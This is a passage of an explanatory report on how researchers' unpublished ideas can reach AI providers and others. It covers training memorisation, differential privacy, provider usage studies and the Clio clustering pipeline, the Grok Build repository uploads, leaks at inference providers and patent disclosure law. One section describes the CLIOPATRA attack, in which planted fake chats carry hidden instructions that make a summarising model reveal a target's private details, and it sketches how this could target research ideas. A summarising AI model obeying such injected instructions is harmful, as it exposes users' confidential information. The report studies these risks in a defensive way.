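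*IdeaTaste* (2026), the closest attempt to measure whether models repeat newly learned ideas, found no sign that they do. It compares research ideas proposed by models with those in papers from 2026. Models released in 2025 matched the papers' ideas 26% of the time, while models released in 2026, some of which could have trained on the papers, matched them only 14% of the time. If training on the papers had helped, the newer models should have matched more often. However, the two groups also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not involve chats.

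A model can produce an idea that matches a researcher's unpublished work without any leak. In *Reconstruction* (2026), models receive only the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cites, with the paper and its date hidden, and try to work out its central idea. Success would show that an idea can be derived from what its author read, unless the paper was in the model's training data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) notes that, in general, outsiders cannot distinguish reasoning from memorisation when the training data is secret.

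A provider could test whether a model repeats unpublished ideas from chats it was trained on. It could write workable but unpublished proof strategies into invented chats, train one model with those chats and another without them, and ask both how to approach the problems those strategies address. It could still use the exposure formula, ranking each planted strategy among the alternatives. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

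### Limiting what any one text can change

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. A record might be one chat or one document. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues define it as follows. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

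Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr means probability, D is the training data with the postdoc's alloy draft, D′ is the same data without it, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The chance of finding any given thing in the finished model is at most e^ε times what it would have been if the postdoc had never uploaded the draft, plus δ. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. With ε = 20, it is nearly half a billion, so the guarantee is very weak.

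Because S can be any set of results, the promise covers ideas as well as wording. If a model would hardly ever suggest a strategy when trained without the draft, it will hardly ever suggest that strategy when trained with the draft. The promise does not cover what the model learns from other sources, such as a colleague who uploads the same finding.

The usual method of training with differential privacy limits how far each record can move the model's parameters, then adds random noise. In the nine-digit experiment, this reduced exposure from 31 to between 1 and 3. The best private model's predictions were about 10% worse than the ordinary model's, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. Later, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that differential privacy sometimes reduced leaks more than other methods but gave unstable results and could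 harm quality.

Less demanding defences lack this guarantee. *TRAP* (2026) reports lower worst-case leakage with little loss of usefulness on student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports. Its tests cover sensitive passages such as personal details, which are easier to mark than the sentence in a draft that contains the idea.

If the provider counted each draft as a separate record, fifty drafts would weaken the guarantee considerably. The factor for all fifty together would be e^(50ε), or about 5 × 10²¹ when ε = 1. A provider can avoid this by treating everything one user sends as a single record, though this further reduces the model's quality. Carlini, Lee and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers rarely used such methods in practice. A university negotiating a contract that allows any training could ask the provider for its value of ε and whether it applies per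 chat or per user.

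## OpenAI's study of 1,819 scientists' messages

A provider can learn from researchers' chats by sorting and counting them, without training a model on them. OpenAI did this in *Science at the Frontier*, released on 16 November 2026. Liao and colleagues analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists, an average of about 320 each. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and two also belong to universities.

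The scientists were taking part in the summer pilot of ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which gives them free accounts. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), their messages came from ordinary chats, ChatGPT's Work mode for longer projects, and Codex. A software classifier labelled each message by research activity, such as reading the literature or writing code, and the team saw only these labels. The team also surveyed 251 participants, nearly all of whom expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

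### What the scientists shared

Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, but messages about research ideas matter more for confidentiality. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages using ChatGPT to form or refine ideas. In about 35% of these messages the scientist supplied a specific question to work on, and in another 36% an existing idea to improve, so roughly seven in ten contained some of the scientist's own thinking. In 23% the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose a question, which reveals less of their own work.

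Scientists also asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests for help with writing, code or theory. Their corrections can give a provider information that isn't in the draft, namely what an expert thinks is wrong with a plausible answer.

许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists, over 450 people, used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik found this worrying, since many journals restrict or forbid reviewing with AI. Some of these scientists may have wanted criticism of their own draft or a colleague's, so the number who uploaded a paper they were reviewing in confidence may be lower.

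### How far to trust the numbers

Everyone in the sample had sought a free AI account. OpenAI said in an update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and would fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery. The lottery prevents OpenAI from choosing favourites among the applicants, but it still leaves out scientists who never applied. The study covers seven fields, from biology to physics, and excludes the humanities and social sciences.

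Participants also knew that OpenAI would not train on their chats by default, so they may have shared ideas that a more cautious colleague with a personal account would have withheld.

The classifier's labels are harder to judge because people are kept from reading the messages, so outsiders cannot measure its error rate on them. If it mistook one message in a hundred for a discussion of research ideas, an average participant with 320 messages would reach the three-message threshold without ever having discussed a research idea.

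Anthropic ran into the same problem when it let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to catch the errors.

### The programme behind the data

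OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026 and expanded it in November. By then 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 100,000 through 2027 | Up to 200,000 |
| Selection | Lottery for the first 10,000 | First come, first served for 50,000 new grants |
| Collaborators | Up to four, from the same institution | Up to two, from the same or another academic institution |
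| Account | Close to the $200-a-month Pro plan | ChatGPT Plus |
| Privacy | "Business-grade" protections | OpenAI's Privacy Policy, in a dedicated workspace |
| Training | Off by default | Off by default |

The comparison with the Pro plan comes from Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. Researchers who received an award before 16 November keep their old terms.

Plus is a personal plan, so a researcher who joined in November depends on a promise specific to the programme. In *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI makes that promise for data shared through the programme account and tells participants to select their Academic Researcher workspace. Someone who keeps working in an old personal workspace by mistake is presumably under the ordinary terms.

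OpenAI does not say on that page what happens to the default when the free seat expires after up to 12 months. It also does not say whether clicking thumbs up makes a conversation available for training, as it does on personal accounts.

### What a promise not to train leaves open

Just before the promise not to train, OpenAI tells participants that it "may use these data to study how ChatGPT is used". This covers their chats and application data, which OpenAI may combine with publicly available data. It promises to publish any findings only in aggregate, de-identified form. The page offers no way to accept the free seat and decline the studies, so researchers consent by joining, but they may paste in paragraphs by co-authors who have not consented.

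The promise of de-identification covers what OpenAI publishes, but not necessarily the data its analysts work with, because anyone linking a scientist's chats to that scientist's published papers must know, at least briefly, whose chats they are. According to 许, Liao considers it an important open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. The obvious way to answer it would be to compare people's chats with their later papers. The terms appear to allow this, though there is no sign that OpenAI has done it.

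OpenAI was already studying scientists' messages before the programme began. With the July launch, it published figures for the month to 20 July. Nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest fifth of users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5% for everyone else. To calculate this, OpenAI had to sort requests by field, by difficulty and by how much each scientist used its products. Most of those requests probably came through ordinary accounts.

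### How software summarises chats that nobody reads

Google and Anthropic have published similar studies. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's models, and Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. The best-documented method is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it step by step in *Clio*.

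First, a small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups answers with similar embeddings. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary. Finally, another model removes clusters whose summaries contain private information. The analysts see titles, summaries and counts.

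Software has therefore read every chat, even though no person has. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so half a million would cost under $250.

In Anthropic's own tests, Clio put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented chats into the right category, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. But Anthropic defines private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. A proof strategy with no name attached doesn't identify anyone, so the models are not instructed to leave it out. The main protection for an unpublished idea is the minimum cluster size.

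### Twelve people with one problem

Suppose twelve mathematicians each have 50 conversations in a month about making the equations of fluid motion break down with a smooth force. The provider requires at least 100 users per cluster, so a cluster containing only their 600 conversations would not qualify. OpenAI has used that number before. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) set a minimum group size of 100 for some results, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

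If the software sorts chats finely enough to give smooth forcing its own cluster, that cluster has only 12 users and disappears. If it sorts more coarsely, those users are grouped with everyone else who asks about breakdown in fluid equations. That broader cluster might grow from 110 users and 900 conversations one month to 122 users and 1,500 conversations the next. Users would have risen by 11% and conversations by 67%, so an analyst could guess that a few people had begun to work very hard on something.

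The summary might reveal more than the counts. The twelve contributed 600 of the cluster's 1,500 conversations, so about 40% of a random sample would be theirs. A model asked to describe the common themes could well mention the force. Because the threshold counts users but the sample is drawn from conversations, a small, busy group can dominate the description of a cluster that has enough users to be published.

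Publishing clusters at two levels of detail can also make the threshold ineffective. If a provider gave the broad cluster's total and the figures for all its visible subgroups, a reader could subtract the subgroups from the total and find that twelve people were left out.

A rise in the number of chats in a cluster is weaker evidence than the rumour that prompted OpenAI's search in September, because the rise may have an innocent cause. A lecture course or a news story can add many chats to a cluster within days, and chats about Navier–Stokes must have multiplied after 8 September.

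The provider can also change the threshold. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it removes the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and Anthropic leaves out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention. Minimum sizes therefore protect a research group from people who see the published clusters, but whether they protect it from the provider depends on the provider's rules.

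### Filling up a cluster from outside

An outsider may also be able to defeat the threshold. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 fake chats that mention the known facts, so that they join the target's real chat in a cluster that reaches the minimum. The fake chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to include the target's details.

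The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the target chats, and the attacker was almost never wrong when it confidently named a disease. The targets were invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. When the dataset grew to 100,000 chats, fewer of them were vulnerable. The attacker must also see the summaries and use several accounts to get past a minimum number of users.

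Nobody seems to have tried this on research ideas, but the same steps would apply. A rival who knows that a group studies blowup in fluids could submit fake chats about it and hope for a summary that names the group's method. In the twelve mathematicians example, 88 fake accounts would bring the hidden cluster up to 100 users.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also had Imperial College London audit the data it shared with the outside groups, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants chats, and that only formal guarantees such as differential privacy would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had judged such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because its output is free text.

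### Why providers should still publish such studies

Without these studies, outsiders would know much less about what researchers give to chatbots. Journals can forbid reviewers to use AI, but they cannot see how many do. OpenAI could make at least a rough count, and it published the figure despite it being unflattering to its product. Codreanu and colleagues note that earlier research relied on publications, citations and patents, which appear late and are imperfect measures of AI use.

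Sorting chats by software is also less intrusive than having contractors read them. It catches abuse that no single conversation would reveal, as when Clio detected a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge the dangers, including misuse of the tool and "group privacy violations", in which combined data reveals something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. Such violations could affect a small research field.

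A provider could considerably reduce worry about confidentiality by letting people opt out of having their messages studied. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, whereas under the academic programme's terms, the provider promises not to train on users' data but may study it.

### Whether anyone has used the data to choose research targets

No public document or report shows that a provider has chosen a research problem by looking at its users' chats. A rumour and published research are enough to explain the two companies' choices in the September disputes.

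When OpenAI launched the academic programme, it said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", nor to try to solve them all itself. Five weeks later it set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. This shows that the company chooses problems and competes with the researchers it supplies, but not that it consulted any usage data.

Usage data would be most useful for less famous questions, but the published categories are too broad to help much. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports heavy use of ChatGPT in computational chemistry and particle physics, which people in those fields would already expect. A provider can sort usage data much more finely internally. In 2024, Clio's lower-level categories already included one on cancer immunology.

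A provider could rule out this use of its data by showing that the people who choose its research problems cannot run or read such analyses. Anthropic came close in the enzyme dispute when it said that its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts. But that statement would be true even if the team had read summaries of clusters.

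## Repository names visible to colleagues and other accidental exposures

The provider can learn from the pattern of a researcher's chats, and sometimes colleagues at the same university can too. In March 2026, Fast Company reported a discovery by Luc Rocher, an associate professor at Oxford, who could see which projects other people at the university had been working on with ChatGPT (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities (exclusive)*). Several other universities had the same problem.

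### What colleagues could see in ChatGPT Edu

Many researchers keep their code, and sometimes the paper, in a repository, which is a project folder that also stores earlier versions of its files. GitHub, the best-known website for repositories, lets owners keep them private. OpenAI's Codex can work on a GitHub repository in the cloud. The user connects the repository to ChatGPT and sets up an "environment", which specifies what Codex should copy onto a computer in a data centre and how to set up that computer.

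In ChatGPT Edu, other people in the university's workspace could see the names of repositories connected to these environments, including private ones, as well as how often the user had worked on each with ChatGPT and when those conversations began. They could not open the private code or data. Oxford has offered ChatGPT Edu to all its students and staff since the 2025/26 academic year, according to the University of Oxford's *GenAI FAQs for students*, so thousands of people could see this information.

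Names and dates can still reveal a lot. Rocher used them to work out that an Oxford student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, and the student confirmed it. If a mathematician had connected a repository called "smooth-forcing-euler" and its activity had suddenly tripled in August, a rival in the same department would have learned the problem and the method, and that something had probably started to work. A supervisor could also have seen how much a student relied on ChatGPT.

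Rocher reported the problem privately to both Oxford and OpenAI, and went to Fast Company because he thought both had responded inadequately. Another Oxford researcher, who asked not to be named, called the university's lack of response naïve and suspected that the data protection team had moved slowly because nothing had reached the public. Oxford now asks people to complete a consent form before they can use the desktop app that includes Codex. Rocher's report may have prompted this requirement, but a form that warns users doesn't change what their colleagues can see.

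The product's sharing settings failed here, and users did not understand what they were sharing. A team in a small company may well want to reuse a colleague's environment, but a university workspace contains competing groups, and examiners alongside the people they examine. OpenAI could have prevented this by keeping each environment private unless its creator chose to share it. The Edu contract's ban on training did not prevent the exposure. Users can reduce the risk by giving repositories names that don't reveal their research.

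### How coding agents collect files

A coding agent chooses much of the material it reads, whereas in an ordinary chat the researcher decides what to paste. For example, the postdoc with the alloy paper might ask an agent to fix the labels on a graph in a folder that holds the plotting script, the table of measurements, the draft and a confidential referee report.

The agent is a program on the postdoc's computer, but the model that directs it runs on the provider's servers. The program sends the model the request, often with a list of the files in the folder. The model returns an instruction to open the plotting script, and the program sends back the script's text. Because the script loads the table, the model then instructs the program to send the table too, perhaps only to check the column names. The program may then run the script and send the model any printed output. This continues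 until the graph looks right.

By then the provider has the unpublished measurements, although the postdoc never pasted them. If the model had opened the referee report while looking for a description of the graph, the provider would have that too.

An agent that works this way sends only what it opens. In July 2026 a security researcher found one that sent everything.

### Grok Build

Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI, which is now also called SpaceXAI. A researcher who publishes as cereblab (2026) tested it in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*. Cereblab recorded the agent's internet traffic, planted a unique phrase in a file, and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files.

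Grok Build uploaded the whole repository anyway, as a single package containing every tracked file and the full history. Cereblab unpacked the captured package and found the planted phrase inside. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result. In a test on a 12-gigabyte folder of random files, Grok Build uploaded more than five gigabytes before cereblab stopped recording. Only 192 kilobytes went to the model, so almost none of the upload was needed to answer the request.

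The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that software around the model sent the repository files through a separate channel, so no instruction to the model could have stopped the upload. Many people mistook this for the model disobeying an order.

The upload also continued after Cereblab switched off "Improve the model", xAI's training opt-out. The test showed that xAI had received and stored the files, but not that it had trained on them. Yet xAI had told customers that none of their code would reach its servers during a session, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

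For a scientist, the repository's version history may be the most sensitive part. If the postdoc writes the paper in a repository, one upload contains all fifty drafts. It also contains a file of participants' names that a student added by mistake last year and deleted the next day, because deleted files remain in earlier versions. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who started the agent in their home directory, which holds all their files, and watched it upload documents, photos and a password database.

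The uploads stopped on 13 July without users installing an update, so xAI could evidently turn them off from its own servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that cereblab tested the same version six more times and saw no uploads. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. The company also published the agent's source code and said it had kept data by default in the early beta, except for customers with zero data retention. But Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many users the uploads had affected, whether anyone had looked at the files, or how a customer could confirm their deletion. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the agent collected whole folders.

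The company added that when users had disabled data upload, "this choice was respected". That seems to contradict cereblab's result, but the two may concern different settings. Commenting on cereblab's post, the user wetlink found that a line in the agent's configuration file did block repository uploads. xAI's statement is true if it meant that line, though few users would have known about it. The recorded traffic contradicts the statement if xAI meant the ordinary privacy switch.

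Other coding agents do not appear to send a copy of the repository. In cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut off its test on a real task. The Stochastic Parrot repeated the experiment on newer versions of all three, with three runs each, and found none of its planted phrases in the traffic. It used one prompt on one computer, and it is an automated site that relies on Claude, so a second independent test would be useful. All three agents still send the files they open.

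The exposure resulted from Grok Build's design and default settings, and xAI could have prevented it by sending only the files a task needed. Researchers can reduce the risk with any agent by starting it in a folder that contains only copies of the files for the task, without the project's history. This precaution does not depend on the provider's settings, but an agent with permission to read the rest of the computer can still read files outside the folder.

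### Shared conversations in search engines

Grok Build itself sent too much, whereas in the summer of 2025 thousands of ChatGPT users published their own conversations, many of them apparently by accident. The "Share" button made a web page with a copy of the conversation up to that point. The sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches.

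At the end of July 2025, Fast Company reported that a Google search limited to the web addresses of shared ChatGPT chats returned nearly 4,500 conversations, some with personal details about health and relationships. The next day, OpenAI removed the checkbox that let users make shared chats appear in search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and said the company was working to get the pages out of search results.

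By then, the news site 404 Media reported, a researcher had collected almost 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. The 143,000 conversations that Obsidian Security describes came from several companies' chatbots, so ChatGPT's box explains only part of the problem.

The exposure happened partly because users ticked the "discoverable" box, but OpenAI's design was the larger cause. Someone sending a chat to a co-author could easily think "discoverable" meant that the co-author could find it, and OpenAI could have left the box out, as it later did. Anyone with a share link can still open the chat without a password, and the chat may include a passage from the draft that the user pasted earlier and forgot. Copying only the useful answer into an email avoids this.

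### Which companies leaked Moore's planted secrets

In the cases so far, the exposure began with the company whose product the researcher chose. A prompt can also pass through companies the researcher has never heard of. Moore and his colleagues at Dragos sent two million prompts between July and November 2026 and found most of the leaks at these companies.

Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter instead of buying access from the company that made a model. The router passes each request to one of many hosting providers, which run models, often open-weight ones, on their own computers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Dragos found attackers stealing data at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker stole all of the couple of hundred planted keys that Dragos had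 sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October.

Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, zero data retention could not have protected the keys, because it applies only after a request is answered. The other two thefts included requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention.

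Dragos also tried to map where prompts went. Each request contained the address of an image on Dragos' own server, so Dragos could detect any system that fetched the image. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify. One router was secretly passing some requests to a marketplace where individual sellers offered cheap access to models. Some sellers had switched on logging and were reading the requests. A person in France manually tried to log in with passwords taken from two prompts.

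Dragos has not named the three hosting providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that OpenRouter had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. It did not name the providers either, so they may be different ones. It said the tests had shown no breach of OpenRouter itself. Three companies have published their own notices, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises. The last column is a judgement on what would have helped.

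| Company | What went wrong | Requests affected | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent put a password-like access token into public code. It opened a private store of customers' prompts. | Mainly four days in June and July 2026, for three models | Keeping no samples of prompts, or keeping the token away from the agent |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that the company had put into use without its full protections. | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November | Finishing the protections first |
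| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to the model's maker, MiniMax. | No dates given | Checking where requests actually went |

Together AI says in *Security event* (2026) that the leak involved only a subset of prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that five of the researchers' planted credentials were among them. Together AI had collected the samples for testing, with authorisation, and customers would have had no way of knowing the store existed.

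One case did involve a company that makes models. Dragos says the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese lab, admitted something similar in a notice of 24 November. Its security software had copied and stored links from some requests, and opened some of them. MiniMax says it has switched this off where it has confirmed the problem, and that it found no sign that other content had leaked.

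An automatic scanner would explain most of those visits, but probably not all. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies infers that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log of links like MiniMax's would have been enough. The episode therefore proves that people saw the link, but not that they read the rest of the prompt.

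None of the published notices comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, Cornelißen reports that a large American provider, also unnamed, opened a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. This suggests that the provider had stored the link, but Dragos did not report that anyone had stolen it. The test is therefore much better evidence about intermediaries than about the risk to a researcher who types into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly. Dragos considers buying directly from the provider the option with the least exposure.

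Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the breached companies were handling real customers' requests alongside the planted ones, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real ones too. The attackers were looking for keys to cloud accounts, which they could use or sell, and would have had little interest in a paper about alloys. However, a stolen draft or interview transcript would not trigger an alert as a planted key does.

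In this case third parties failed, and the customer's choice of route determined which ones could fail. A lab sending ten thousand interview excerpts can select its hosting provider by name instead of using the cheapest route. On OpenRouter, it can also restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and exclude providers that may store data, which the default setting allows. Turning off training in the account excludes only providers that train on data. For the most sensitive material, a lab can run an open-weight model on its own computer with a free program such as Ollama, as long as it avoids Ollama's cloud mode, which processes prompts elsewhere.

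## Patent rights and trade secrets after an invention is typed into a chatbot

Some universities warn that researchers can lose a patent by describing the invention to the wrong chatbot, even if the description never leaks. In January 2026 the IDEA Center, which patents and licenses inventions made at the University of Notre Dame, told researchers to use only university-approved AI tools for anything they might want to patent. According to Notre Dame's *Use of AI Tools and Potential Impact on Patentability*, the university's contracts stop the makers of those tools from training on users' data or sharing it outside a protected environment, while entering an invention into other tools "may create risks for patent protection".

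No court seems to have decided whether typing an invention into a chatbot makes it public. Poland (2026) noted the lack of a ruling in February in *Accidental AI Forfeiture*, and the patent lawyers Golan, Cowles and Chaclas (2026) still treated the question as open in May in *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases about library books, e-mails and grapevines.

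### What counts as public

In patent law, an invention stops being new once it becomes available to the public. Section 102 of the US patent statute (35 U.S.C.) bars a patent if the invention was on sale, in public use, in a printed publication or "otherwise available to the public" before the inventor filed. It also gives inventors a grace period, under which certain disclosures that come from the inventor do not count if the inventor files within a year (National Law Review, *Disclosure to Generative-AI Tools Can Create Patent Prosecution Risk*, 2026).

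Similarly, Article 54 of the European Patent Convention requires that an invention not be part of "everything made available to the public" before the filing date, a phrase that the European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* describe as deliberately wide. But Europe has almost no grace period. Article 55 excuses a disclosure in the six months before filing only if it resulted from an evident abuse of the inventor's rights, such as theft, or took place at an officially recognised international exhibition. A chemist who presents a new compound at an ordinary conference the day before filing can still get a US patent but not a European one.

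Information can be public even if nobody has looked at it. DLA Piper's *Before you prompt* (2026) describes a Canadian ruling that a book in a public library counts as public even if it sits in an obscure corner and nobody has read it. In the American case *In re Hall*, one thesis catalogued and shelved in a university library also counted as public.

The European Patent Office considers information public if even one person who is free to pass it on has access to it. But the access must be practical, according to the office's *Ways of making information available to the public*. In decision T 1553/06, the office's appeal board held that a web page was public if people could find it through a search engine, using keywords related to its content, and if it stayed online long enough for someone to read it.

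Courts also ask whether the people who received the information had to keep it secret. In 1881 the US Supreme Court held that even one person's use of an invention can be public use if nothing restricts what that person does with it. In *Delano Farms* (2015), growers who received unreleased grape plants had signed no confidentiality agreement, but the circumstances implied secrecy, so the plants were not in public use.

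### Whether a private prompt is public

Some lawyers think a prompt may count as public because the terms of consumer accounts usually let the provider train on it and have people review it. Golan and colleagues argue that a provider with such terms owes the user no duty of secrecy, so it is hard to treat a prompt as a private communication. They add that an invention in the training data may count as accessible to the public because the model could output it to other users, perhaps in different words.

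European decisions give this argument some support. According to the European Patent Office's *Availability to the public*, an ordinary commercial transaction does not by itself create an implied duty of secrecy. A chatbot subscription looks like such a transaction. Mondaq's *Does using ChatGPT count as a public disclosure?*, written early in ChatGPT's history, goes further, arguing that an invention probably becomes public as soon as OpenAI's employees could read it, because they have not signed a confidentiality agreement with the user.

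That reasoning overlooks the duties reviewers owe their employer. OpenAI says it shares content with service providers under confidentiality obligations, so a contractor who rates a chat is not free to publish it. The European Patent Office's guidelines for international applications, reproduced in xepc.eu's *Internet disclosures*, treat information as public only if there was "no bar of confidentiality" on its use or spread. A reviewer's contract is such a bar, even though the user is not a party to it. The provider is a harder case because its terms allow it to use the text.

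The inventor's main argument is that no outsider can find the prompt, because a chat behind a login is in no catalogue and search engines do not list it. The closest European precedent concerns e-mail. In the European Patent Office case *T 0002/09* (2012), an opponent argued that an e-mail was public because it had passed through other companies' servers, where someone might lawfully have intercepted it. The board held that sending an e-mail over the internet did not by itself make its contents public. The comparison is limited because, as Wolters Kluwer's *T2/09, European Patent Office (Appeals Court), 12 March 2012* makes clear, the e-mail's sender and recipient were both bound to secrecy, whereas the chatbot provider that receives a prompt usually isn't.

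Training on the prompt would weaken the inventor's position less than it might seem. American courts ask whether an interested person could have found the information with reasonable diligence. Hayes and colleagues found that even the easiest training texts in their tests were impractical to extract, so searching a model for one invention would go well beyond reasonable diligence. Golan and colleagues compare chatbots with an AI tool that the US Patent and Trademark Office used to find the ten most relevant earlier documents for an application, but a chatbot does not let users search other people's chats.

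A disclosure must also contain enough detail for a specialist to make the invention. Poland imagines an engineer named Jane who asks a chatbot for suppliers of one ingredient and mentions that her company uses it in a 12-step process, with a new reaction and a named catalyst at step 7. Poland counts this as enough detail, but only because a specialist could start reverse-engineering from it. That seems too generous to someone challenging the patent, since Jane left out the other 11 steps. If her prompt were public, though, a patent examiner could still combine it with other documents to argue that the finished process was obvious.

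Pasting a whole manuscript is more dangerous than asking a question like Jane's. UT Southwestern's *Public Disclosures* points out that even ChatGPT's free version accepted about 5,000 to 6,000 words at once, enough for a complete description of an invention.

On balance, an inventor who typed a description into an ordinary chat and never shared it has the better argument that the invention was not made public. Opting out of training strengthens that argument, because a model cannot reproduce text it was not trained on, but it doesn't oblige the provider to keep the text secret. A business contract can both exclude the text from training and require secrecy, so Notre Dame is right to steer inventors towards approved tools.

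Publishing the chat through a link is much riskier. The ChatGPT conversations that Google listed in the summer of 2025 would probably have met the European test for when a web page counts as public, because anyone could find them with a few keywords. This fits the argument in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights* (Akopyan, 2026) that the damage comes from bad channels and bad judgment, and that most warnings about AI misidentify the cause.

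Patent offices have not said whether typing an invention into a chatbot discloses it. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) warned patent attorneys that using AI to search or draft could reveal clients' confidential information to third parties. According to IPWatchdog's *Tips for Using AI Tools After the USPTO's Recent Guidance for Practitioners* (2024), the guidance did not address the legal consequences of such a disclosure. The USPTO's November 2025 guidance on inventorship compares generative AI to laboratory equipment. Golan and colleagues note that it covers who can be an inventor when AI helps, but not whether using AI discloses the invention.

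The European Patent Office's 2026 guidelines now cover AI, but Mathys & Squire (2026) report that the guidelines mainly hold applicants responsible for whatever they file, however they wrote it. CIPA, the UK's professional body for patent attorneys, warned in its *AI guidance for SMEs and creators* (2025) that typing an idea into an insecure tool "may count as sharing the invention publicly".

### A compound pasted in March and filed in June

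Suppose a chemist pastes the structure of a new compound into a consumer chatbot account on 10 March 2026, and the university files patent applications in the US and Europe on 15 June, 97 days later. The university's patent rights depend on when, if ever, a court thinks the compound became public.

| The court's view | US application | European application |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt never became public | Still new | Still new |
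| The prompt became public when the chemist sent it | Still new, because the grace period runs to 10 March 2027 | No longer new |
| The compound became public when a model gave it to a stranger in November | Still new | Still new |

The last two rows reflect a disagreement that Golan and colleagues expect over when disclosure occurs. A court could decide that it occurs when the chat is sent, or only when a model repeats the information to someone else. The second approach would usually favour an inventor who files quickly, because a provider needs time to turn a March chat into training data, train a model on it and release that model.

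The structure alone would count against the chemist only if a specialist could work out how to make the compound. If the synthesis is routine, the drawing may be enough. If the group needed two years to find a route, the drawing probably does not fully disclose the compound, but the synthesis plan would.

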